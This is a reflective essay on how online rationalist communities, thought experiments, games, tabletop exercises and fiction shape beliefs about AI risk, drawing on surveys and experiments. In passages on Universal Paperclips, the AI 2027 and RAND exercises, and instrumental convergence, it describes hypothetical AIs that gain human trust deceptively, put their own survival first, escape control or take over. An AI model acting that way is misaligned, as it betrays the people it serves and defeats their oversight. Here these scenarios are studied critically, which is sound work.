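Participants also correct each other in public. The 1999 singularitarian list had a subject tag for pointing out errors of reasoning, and Yudkowsky asked bystanders to say who was right, so that the winner could stop arguing without seeming to concede. On LessWrong, readers vote comments up or down. Na and DeDeo tested how a comment's style of argument relates to its score. They used software to sort argumentative words and phrases into six patterns, based on which ones tend to appear together, then compared the scores of comments dominated by each pattern.

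LessWrong users reasoned about probabilities more than users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate (20.7% of the pattern use against 16.1%). Yet despite the site's reputation, LessWrong comments dominated by probabilistic language scored 0.37 points below the site's average of 3.53, while personal or anecdotal comments scored 0.54 above it. On AI topics, probabilistic comments no longer scored lower, but personal comments still scored 0.32 higher. The categories are crude, since a phrase like "definitely agree" counts as personal. Votes are also a poor guide to persuasion. On ChangeMyView, where users mark the comments that changed their minds, probabilistic comments were 15% more likely than average to be marked, even though they gained no extra votes.

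Good contributors gain status, sometimes more than a university post would bring them. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the site's advice that one way to earn this trust is to post a lot of good material on LessWrong about alignment, the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. This system gives a talented student with no credentials a real chance, but it also lets existing members decide what counts as talent.

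### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky wrote a very long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry grows up with a professor as his adoptive father and tries to discover the laws of magic by experiment. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit the story and Yudkowsky's essays on existential risk with helping them decide to enter the field. Harry Potter fan fiction was common enough on LessWrong that Na and DeDeo had to filter it out of their data.

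The story is about wizards, not AI, so it can hardly have given readers a date or a probability for superintelligence. It probably influenced them by making a style of thinking attractive. Readers who enjoyed watching Harry reason could go on to the author's essays, which led to the subject of AI. *The Terminator* influences people differently, because it gives them a picture of machines killing people but no community to join afterwards.

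As with Dillon's interviews, the evidence is people's own recollections, and nobody has counted the readers who finished the story and went into other fields. The researchers also credit the essays, so it is hard to say how much the fiction added.

### From forum to salary

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, introduces the AI safety community by describing a hypothetical student who follows a typical path into it. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds the forums. She decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and spends her spare time reading safety research that other members have posted. The paper identifies four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting,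 safety research, and prize competitions.

Funding greatly expanded the opportunities to work on these ideas. The Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for many of the community's projects in 2022, until FTX went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Max More commented that the Extropians had come too early for such funding and programmes.

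People have more to lose by giving up a belief once their career depends on it. A researcher who stops believing in the intelligence explosion may lose a salary, a grant and a circle of friends, while a student would lose only an interesting hobby. The same is true in most professions, and AI companies employ far more people with a financial reason to believe the opposite, that their products are safe. Still, this pressure is a reason to give some weight to a person's first impression of the arguments, alongside the view they hold after ten years in the field.

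### Do people who know the vocabulary worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or postgraduate experience of AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. The respondents rated how well they knew four concepts common on the forums.

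| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
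| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract misstates the survey's figures by giving 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all. Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning.

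Respondents who knew AI safety terms worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents familiar with "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

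A small group of safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. They came mainly from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work, and they disagreed far more strongly than any other group with the claim that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics). If they also scored two points higher than the other respondents on the survey's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference among those others, a rough calculation still gives a correlation of nearly −0.2.

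Respondents also didn't need to know the jargon to be concerned. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for that idea, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They might have got the idea from colleagues, the news or a film, or worked it out themselves.

### Persuasion or selection?

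Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. On this view, more people would be persuaded to worry if they read the arguments. Alternatively, people who already worry may seek out the forums and learn the vocabulary there, while people who find the subject silly never read enough to learn it. Either explanation would produce a correlation between knowing the literature and worrying about AI risk.

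Some people were certainly persuaded. The SL4 memoirist remembers Yudkowsky's many arguments that artificial general intelligence is dangerous by default, and was "eventually convinced". Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast, so a prior fear of AI cannot explain why he was on the lists. But the memoirist also mentions participants who remain unconvinced. The writer Mark O'Connell spent months listening to Bostrom and others for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). In The Irish Times in September 2026, he granted that their ideas are no longer fringe but said that he finds the threat of extinction no more convincing than he did then.

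Selection can also increase the share of a community that is worried about AI without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a forum has 100 new members, 50 of them worried. Each year half of the remaining unworried members get bored and leave, while all the worried ones stay. The worried share rises from 50% to 67% after one year and 80% after two. A member who stayed might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the arguments were persuading people.

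Selection probably explains most of the pattern in Field's survey. The most knowledgeable group was largely people who had already joined a safety fellowship, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and a short reading on AI risk barely changed respondents' views. That last result is weak evidence about the effect of years of argument on a forum, where persuasion would be slower and probably stronger. A better test would be to survey people when they join and again a year later, including those who have left.

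### The echo-chamber charge

Critics say the communities mistake their own agreement for evidence. Ahmed makes this charge most bluntly in a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, whose description refers to a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Transformer reports that researchers in the San Francisco area often live with, work with and date one another, and that their funders belong to the same circles. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

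Some insiders agree. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog finds members' views on artificial general intelligence "suspiciously correlated", as though they spread through friendships and popular essays more than through independent thought. This affects how much others can learn from the community's forecasts. If twenty people say AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, their agreement is informative if each worked out the number separately, but adds very little if they all took it from the same essay.

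The communities reply that they reward disagreement, and they have some good examples. Their best-known institute published Hanson's case against its own founder. For a time, the most popular post on LessWrong was a critical assessment of that institute by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Transformer's article is another example, because the magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more disagreement than expected with the standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

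These examples show that members don't all think alike, but they don't fully answer the charge. Experts who have chosen careers in AI safety can disagree about almost everything except whether the field is worth a career, because the people most likely to dispute that have left or never joined.

Members also bet on their disagreements, as Hanson has long recommended. To bet, both sides have to state exactly what they expect, and the loser loses money as well as reputation. This works well for questions such as whether an AI will pass a particular test by a particular date, and anyone can compare the forums' record on such questions with other people's. But the belief that matters most to members is that AI will kill everyone, and betting works badly for that because the winners couldn't collect.

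Later events offer a further defence of these communities. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and it is now one of the most popular subjects among computer science students. People who cut themselves off from mainstream opinion kept working on very capable AI while the mainstream ignored it, and such AI has since arrived. A more open community might have dropped the subject. But being right about AI's progress is only modest evidence that they are right about its danger, because the arguments for instrumental convergence are separate from those about how fast AI would improve.

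*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to keep the close community but make its work easier for outsiders to challenge. Ahmed and her colleagues had found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. The proposed code would have researchers document their claims, share their materials publicly by default, and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems. This would help more with experiments, which outsiders can repeat, than with the older arguments about what a superintelligence would want, which do not yet have experiments to repeat.

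## What do games, jokes and role-play add?

The communities that argued about superintelligence also joked about it, built games around it and acted it out. A reader of *Accelerando* only has to follow the plot, whereas someone playing a game has to decide what to do, perhaps as a government, a company or the AI itself. Making these decisions may teach players things that a novel can't, but it also gives whoever wrote the rules a good deal of influence over what they learn.

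### The paperclip maximiser

Probably the best-known thought experiment about AI risk began as a brief illustration in a six-page paper. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The machine is dangerous to people because they and their cities contain material it can use, not because it hates them.

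The choice of paperclips was deliberate. According to *paperclip maximizer* (2022), nobody is likely to give an AI this goal, and it carries no emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Readers can therefore concentrate on the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people find pointless. More respectable goals lead to similar outcomes. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives two examples: a machine that turns all available matter into computers to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and one that maximises smiles by rebuilding human faces.

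The story has changed a little in retelling. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, begins its version with a paperclip business for which such a machine "seems harmless enough". The business gets exactly what it asked for, whereas Bostrom's programmers failed to give the machine the goal they intended. The newer version is easier to remember but easier to dismiss, since a business could ask for something more sensible.

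In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player acts as an AI that makes paperclips. The screen shows little except numbers and buttons. At first each click makes one paperclip, and the player sells clips to pay for wire and for devices that click automatically. As the player succeeds, the AI's human owners trust it more, which lets the player add processors and memory. The player can also earn trust by curing cancer and male baldness. With enough trust, the player can release a fleet of hypnotic drones. After that, humans no longer matter in the game, and the player turns the Earth and eventually the universe into paperclips.

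The game is a very good explanation of instrumental convergence. Players buy processors to make paperclips faster, without being told to seek power. They also cure cancer purely to gain people's trust, which illustrates that helpful behaviour doesn't prove good intentions. But Lantz decided which upgrades exist and what they lead to, and human players also want to see the next stage. Playing the game makes Bostrom's argument easier to understand without making its assumptions more likely to be true. The main assumption is that real AI systems would pursue one fixed goal without limit.

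### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment that became famous as Roko's basilisk. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible, and the sooner it exists, the more lives it can save. To give people a reason to hurry, it might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who knew it could exist and did not help to build it, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of them. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so explaining the idea puts the listener at risk. The name comes from the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

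The argument has serious weaknesses. Once the machine exists, punishing people can't make it arrive earlier, so it would gain nothing unless it followed an unusual theory of rational choice, in which agents carry out threats because others could have predicted that they would. People in 2010 would also have had to predict the machine's policy accurately, which Vinge thought humans could not do with a superior mind. And a different machine might punish the opposite behaviour. In *Roko's Wager* (2022), a short story in Sci Phi Journal, engineers take the threat seriously and build the basilisk, but it turns out to have sound ethics and to find its existence a burden, so it has no obvious reason to thank them.

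The notice banning the topic from the forum, quoted in Singler's *dont read this post* (2016), said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". According to the wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, the ban lasted five years, and later accounts dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or unimportant. The notice is therefore some evidence that a few people were frightened, but it isn't evidence that many were.

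Roko's basilisk's reputation as a forbidden idea also made it a good joke, which the anthropologist Beth Singler used for the title of a post. In 2018 Elon Musk reportedly thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko", found that the musician Grimes had already made it in a music video, and contacted her. People can pass on a joke like this without believing any of it. In Vicsek and Pinter's terms, the basilisk spread widely as something to imagine, and its fame is weak evidence of how many people expected it.

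Singler's article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* traces the form of Roko's idea to older religious arguments and treats the expectation that the singularity will be a being with its own aims as "implicit religion". The closest religious parallel is Pascal's wager, which The Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?* describes as an eternal insurance policy, because believers lose little if God does not exist and avoid losing everything if he does. Singler found it interesting that an explicitly secular community had adopted religious stories and categories, in comments also reported in Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further and presents Roko's idea as a literal example of religious belief in the technology world.

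That goes too far, given that the forum's founder suppressed the idea and its users mostly rejected it. Singler's narrower claim is more convincing, but it only explains where the story got its shape, and a story with a religious shape can still be about a real danger. The basilisk fails because of weaknesses in its reasoning, which don't depend on whether Pascal influenced it.

### Building a world together

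Volunteers have been writing Orion's Arm, a shared science fiction setting, since 2000. Its online encyclopaedia covers more than ten thousand years of future history, and contributors have to respect known physics, so ships can't travel faster than light. AIs as powerful as gods rule much of this society. To get around Vinge's wall, the project ranks minds by how many singularities separate them from ordinary humans. A mind at one level can't fully understand those above it, so contributors can describe the gods' subjects and wars without inventing the gods' thoughts. Each new entry also has to fit the existing ones, but this consistency can't make the setting accurate.

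The Future of Life Institute used a similar method to collect hopeful futures. Contest entries had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules, but did not have to be predictions, according to the institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Under the rules listed in its *Worldbuilding competition*, the year is 2045 and AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants had to write a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045, or 48 in all, as well as stories about daily life.

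The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) worldbuilding contest drew about 150 entries and had twenty finalists, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* by Wagner, a contestant. Eight entries won, and in the institute's *Imagine A World* the organisers declined to endorse any one idea. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and another Cambridge centre won a second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In their world, "Core Central", a single central AI system governs and nation states eventually give way.

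The timeline is useful because entrants had to say what happened in a particular year, such as 2031, which is much harder than writing that humanity learned to live with AGI. But every entry had to include AGI by 2040 and a good outcome, so their agreement on those points isn't evidence that either is likely. One entrant told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AGI would probably arrive much more slowly than in their own story. They thought it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive. The tone of the entries also followed the brief in the institute's 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, which asked for works about the risks of superintelligence and received more than 180 submissions.

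### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing session in which people act as governments or companies in an unfolding scenario. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed Intelligence Rising, one of the best-documented exercises about AI. Anders Sandberg, a founder of Orion's Arm, helped design it. It started as free role-play, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* explains that fixed rules later made sessions more consistent and easier to run.

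Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in detail in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Usually 8 to 12 people divide into teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions, in its own words, and decides which AI research to fund. Teams can keep these choices secret, and all commit before learning what the others have chosen.

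The facilitator then rules on what happens. If the Chinese team tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the result depends on how much "cyber power" each side has built and on a roll of the dice. Research unlocks more capable AI, which creates new problems for the governments, and a score tracks global stability. The final stage is "radically transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of farming or the steam engine. A team ready to deploy it can go ahead or wait for more safety work. If the team deploys it, another dice roll decides whether the system is safe.

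The think tank RAND builds the debrief into its exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first decisions given what they now know. Some groups in the same series also work out what the government could have done before the crisis.

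The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy, according to the project's *About Us* page. A later version starts in January 2028, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. In that version, players take the parts of governments, a company's leaders, its safety team, the public and the AIs. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays everyone else.

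In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. A dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's. The role let him experience the crisis from the machine's side, but he admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Campbell pointed out this problem to Vinge in the 1960s, and role-play doesn't solve it, because the AI is only as clever as the person playing it. An exercise can still show how people might react to a clever opponent.

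### Do recurring outcomes come from the world or from the rules?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies raced each other in almost every game where research was public. Players often lied, and teams that fell behind sometimes attacked the leader. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. In almost all the games, facilitators gave the deploying team an explicit chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

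Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list the rules that affect many of these patterns. Some of those rules nearly guarantee the result, so the patterns may not predict how an AI race will go.

| What facilitators saw repeatedly | A rule that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies' progress creates new problems unless governments act first |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the United States does | The US team has to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or in court |
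| US strategy changes abruptly | Every two turns the US has an election, which a dice roll helps to decide |
| Countries break AI treaties | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |

These rules may well be realistic, since Congress would resist a government takeover of Microsoft. But the evidence for that is what the designers already knew about Congress, and playing the game 43 times doesn't add to it.

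At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Five took place at effective altruism conferences. Players who knew about AI risk should, if anything, have been more cautious than real executives, so their refusal to wait is one of the more worrying results. However, a team may lose the game by waiting, and its players suffer no real harm if they end the world in the game.

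The portrayal of China is less reliable. The facilitators found that players made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Over the years, the facilitators themselves became more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. But 21 of the games were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and most of the people playing Chinese officials were European or American. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they acknowledge how much this could bias their conclusions.

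The AI 2027 exercise has similar problems. Most runs end in superintelligence, as one would expect when play begins with a superhuman programmer. More than a dozen sessions informed the published scenario, and further sessions then took their starting point from it, so the exercise can't independently confirm the story. Changing one assumption can also reverse the ending. The humans won easily in a variant where an unusually cautious and competent US government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily when China had those qualities instead. Each result comes from a single game, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat any one ending as typical.

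### What the exercises are good for

In 2019, Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they judged that this exaggerated pace had been more accurate than their own best estimates, though they were assessing their own game. The game also focused too heavily on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while smaller companies built many of the best systems.

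Exercises probably help more with preparedness than with prediction. In the RAND sessions, players found that the military readiness around Taiwan needed to respond to an attack by China conflicted with the rapid cooperation with China needed to respond to a runaway AI. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The scenario hid the attacker's identity, so it was bound to make identification seem important. The conflict between the two responses is more informative, because it would arise in any real attack with the same suspects.

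The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and junior analysts made up nine of the twelve players in one session. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals exploit an AI model that the players' own government has funded. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling something a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A government can fix that gap without knowing whether this particular crisis will ever happen, but an exercise leaves a country no better prepared if nobody acts on its findings.

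### Writing yourself into the story

The evidence from exercises consists mostly of facilitators' impressions, with no comparison group. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on a different kind of participation, in which people wrote a story about their own lives with an AI's help. The system used details participants gave about themselves to write an opening and plan a plot, then suggested short continuations as they typed, which they could accept or ignore. The experiments were about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI.

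Some participants instead read a vignette on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The main outcome was psychological closeness, or how close a risk feels to one's own life. Compared with reading the vignette, co-writing raised closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of vignette readers.

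One weakness of the science funding experiment is that the two groups got different stories as well as different formats. The vignette was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the co-writers described waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the satellite experiment, both groups dealt with a cyberattack and the effect on closeness was almost the same, so the difference in stories probably doesn't explain much of the effect.

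Effects on policy attitudes varied far more. Co-writing increased support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the vignette, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on science funding was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. People who already knew something about science funding barely changed their views. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, so the results of the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

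A similar exercise might well make a risk from AI feel closer, especially to people who have thought little about it. Neither experiment measured accuracy, so it is unclear whether the exercise would improve their judgement. A participant who came to feel that a satellite attack was close to home could have become better or worse at estimating how likely one is. The system can also personalise almost any premise. For example, the sample set-up that Ashkinaze and colleagues provide for other researchers is a scenario in which gravity stops working.

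## Do films, novels and written warnings change what people expect of AI?

Almost everybody has heard of *The Terminator*. Vicsek and Pinter looked for the influence of such films when they interviewed students in Budapest.

The 60 students were undergraduates aged 19 to 23. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students took science or engineering courses or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected.

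### Vivid dystopias and thin utopias

The students readily described bad futures. One imagined a civil war between humans and robots in which "everything is in flames", followed by something like a machine dictatorship, and added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand in this way, assuming the interviewer knew it.

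The good futures were much vaguer. Students mentioned better healthcare and education, or robots that wash the dishes, and by far the most common theme was that life would be easier. One student's utopia was an extension of robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled homes, which people could already buy in 2021. Hardly anyone cited a positive film, and the few titles mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is very utopian.

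Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think the students had hope but few stories to build on. People can borrow the characters, turning point and ending of a robot uprising from a film, but they have to invent a good society almost from nothing. This gap could narrow the range of futures people consider, even if nobody believes the films.

The interviews are better evidence that the gap exists than that films cause it. Several students pointed out that films need conflict to attract viewers. That may explain why the films are dark, but conflict might also make a disaster easier to improvise, even for someone who had never seen such a film. Describing a city on fire takes less thought than describing how a good society would pay for its hospitals. The study had no comparison with people who had grown up without such films, or with a technology that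 has no famous films. Either would help to show whether the gap comes from the films or from disasters being easier to describe.

The students expected much milder outcomes than they could imagine. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest saw some truth in it but thought it was heavily exaggerated. The students thought the worst scenarios were unlikely and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away, but they thought helpful household robots were much more achievable.

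Fifty of the 60 students still mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that films give people a way of thinking about AI that they keep even when they don't believe the plots. This is plausible, though interviews alone cannot confirm it. Films may also make some people less worried about AI. A few students had become more positive about it because they found the films too negative, and Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

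### What people in Britain had heard and believed

*Scary Robots*, published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019, well before ChatGPT, surveyed a much broader group, 1,078 members of an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the UK population. It presented eight short claims about AI, four hopes and four fears, which two of the researchers had earlier identified in Western stories and commentary. Respondents said whether they had heard each claim, then rated how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was on ten-point scales. In the table, "concerned" and "unlikely" cover the lowest three points of a scale, and "likely" covers the highest three.

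| Claim about what AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
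| Improve medicine so much that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Almost twice as many British respondents thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than humans as thought it unlikely, and about a fifth expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime. This claim is far milder than a robot war, and someone could agree with it just because computers can beat people at chess. The British respondents were therefore not necessarily more alarmed than the students in Budapest.

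The claims that more people had heard were mostly the ones that more people believed. Repetition may have made them believable. But journalists and film-makers may also repeat claims that already sound plausible, and people may more easily remember hearing claims they agree with. A survey that asks everyone only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Of 622 people who explained AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. The contrast with Budapest probably has a lot to do with the questions. People tend to mention films when asked to describe a nightmare, but mostly talk about computers and robots when asked to define AI. Cave and colleagues considered 14 mentions too few to support a conclusion and suggested further research on where people's hopes and fears come from.

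### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

Two literature reviews disagree about how fiction affects people's views of AI. Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, conclude that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research in English, concludes that science fiction has no simple effect on the public and that much depends on context. Pintér also co-wrote the Budapest study, so his review is not an independent check on it.

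Duan and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Their table lists nine studies, although they give the number as eight in the text, and they rated most as medium quality. Some of the studies did not measure effects on an audience. For example, one sorted more than 300 works by the hopes and fears they contain, and another compared Chinese and American newspaper coverage of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

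The clearest measurement in the table comes from a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI, with a correlation of 0.06. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in fear that goes along with viewing, which is less than half of one percent. The result is "significant" only in the statistical sense that chance would rarely produce it in such a large sample. (The reviews even disagree about who found that 26% of Americans had a raised fear of robots and AI. Pintér credits Liang and Lee, which looks right because their paper is about that fear, while Duan and colleagues credit a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics.)

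Even a strong correlation would not show that films cause fear, because anxious people may prefer frightening films. People fascinated by technology may also watch more science fiction and think more about what could go wrong with AI. Liang and Lee controlled for the usual demographic differences, but age and education are poor indicators of how anxious or curious someone is.

A weak correlation does not show that films are harmless either. The student who had never seen *The Terminator* knew its plot from popular culture, and another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes. If nearly everyone absorbs the same images, heavy and light viewers will have similar fears, and comparing them will miss most of the films' effect.

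Results vary across the other studies in Pintér's review. In a US survey by Paul Brewer and colleagues, science fiction viewing alone did not predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, while fans who often talked about technology were less supportive. In another study, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about robots, and nearly half then called a machine takeover realistic. Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand.

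### Experiments with a label and with a film

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning what each participant sees. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did this in a study of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2013 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in an article for Good Authority. They published the academic paper in 2018.

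They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, putting this question before the ones about the weapons for half of the sample and after them for the other half. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the phrase made no difference to support for a ban campaign.

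People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. The films may not have caused the general opposition, because people chose for themselves how much to watch. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because its timing was random, but it applies to only a small part of the sample.

This is fairly good evidence that the campaigners' phrase did not create public opposition. In open-ended answers, most people gave moral and tactical reasons for opposing the weapons, and few mentioned fiction. The survey is much weaker evidence about films, because a question about *The Terminator* only reminds people of what they already know, and most Americans had known about killer robots for decades by 2013. It also measured support for a type of weapon, not what people expect AI to do.

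A survey by James Bingaman and colleagues, which Pintér also describes, did find that framing AI as social progress or as Pandora's box affected people's support for developing or banning it. The material combined text with pictures, some of them from films, so the films may have contributed little.

Very few experiments have used an entire film. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his household robot, or a time-travel comedy without robots. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, and how willing they would be to use one.

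Students who watched the robot film had a clearer idea, by one point on a five-point scale. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea makes robots feel more relevant to viewers, who then become more willing to use one. But they randomised only the film, so students who already liked robots might have given higher ratings on all three measures.

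A film can apparently show people what a robot carer might do all day without making them want one. But the experiment was small and the film was friendly in tone. The researchers also did not ask participants how soon such robots would arrive, and every participant read in the questionnaire that they would be in wide use within a few years. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly found that co-writing stories with an AI made distant risks feel close but changed people's attitudes less reliably.

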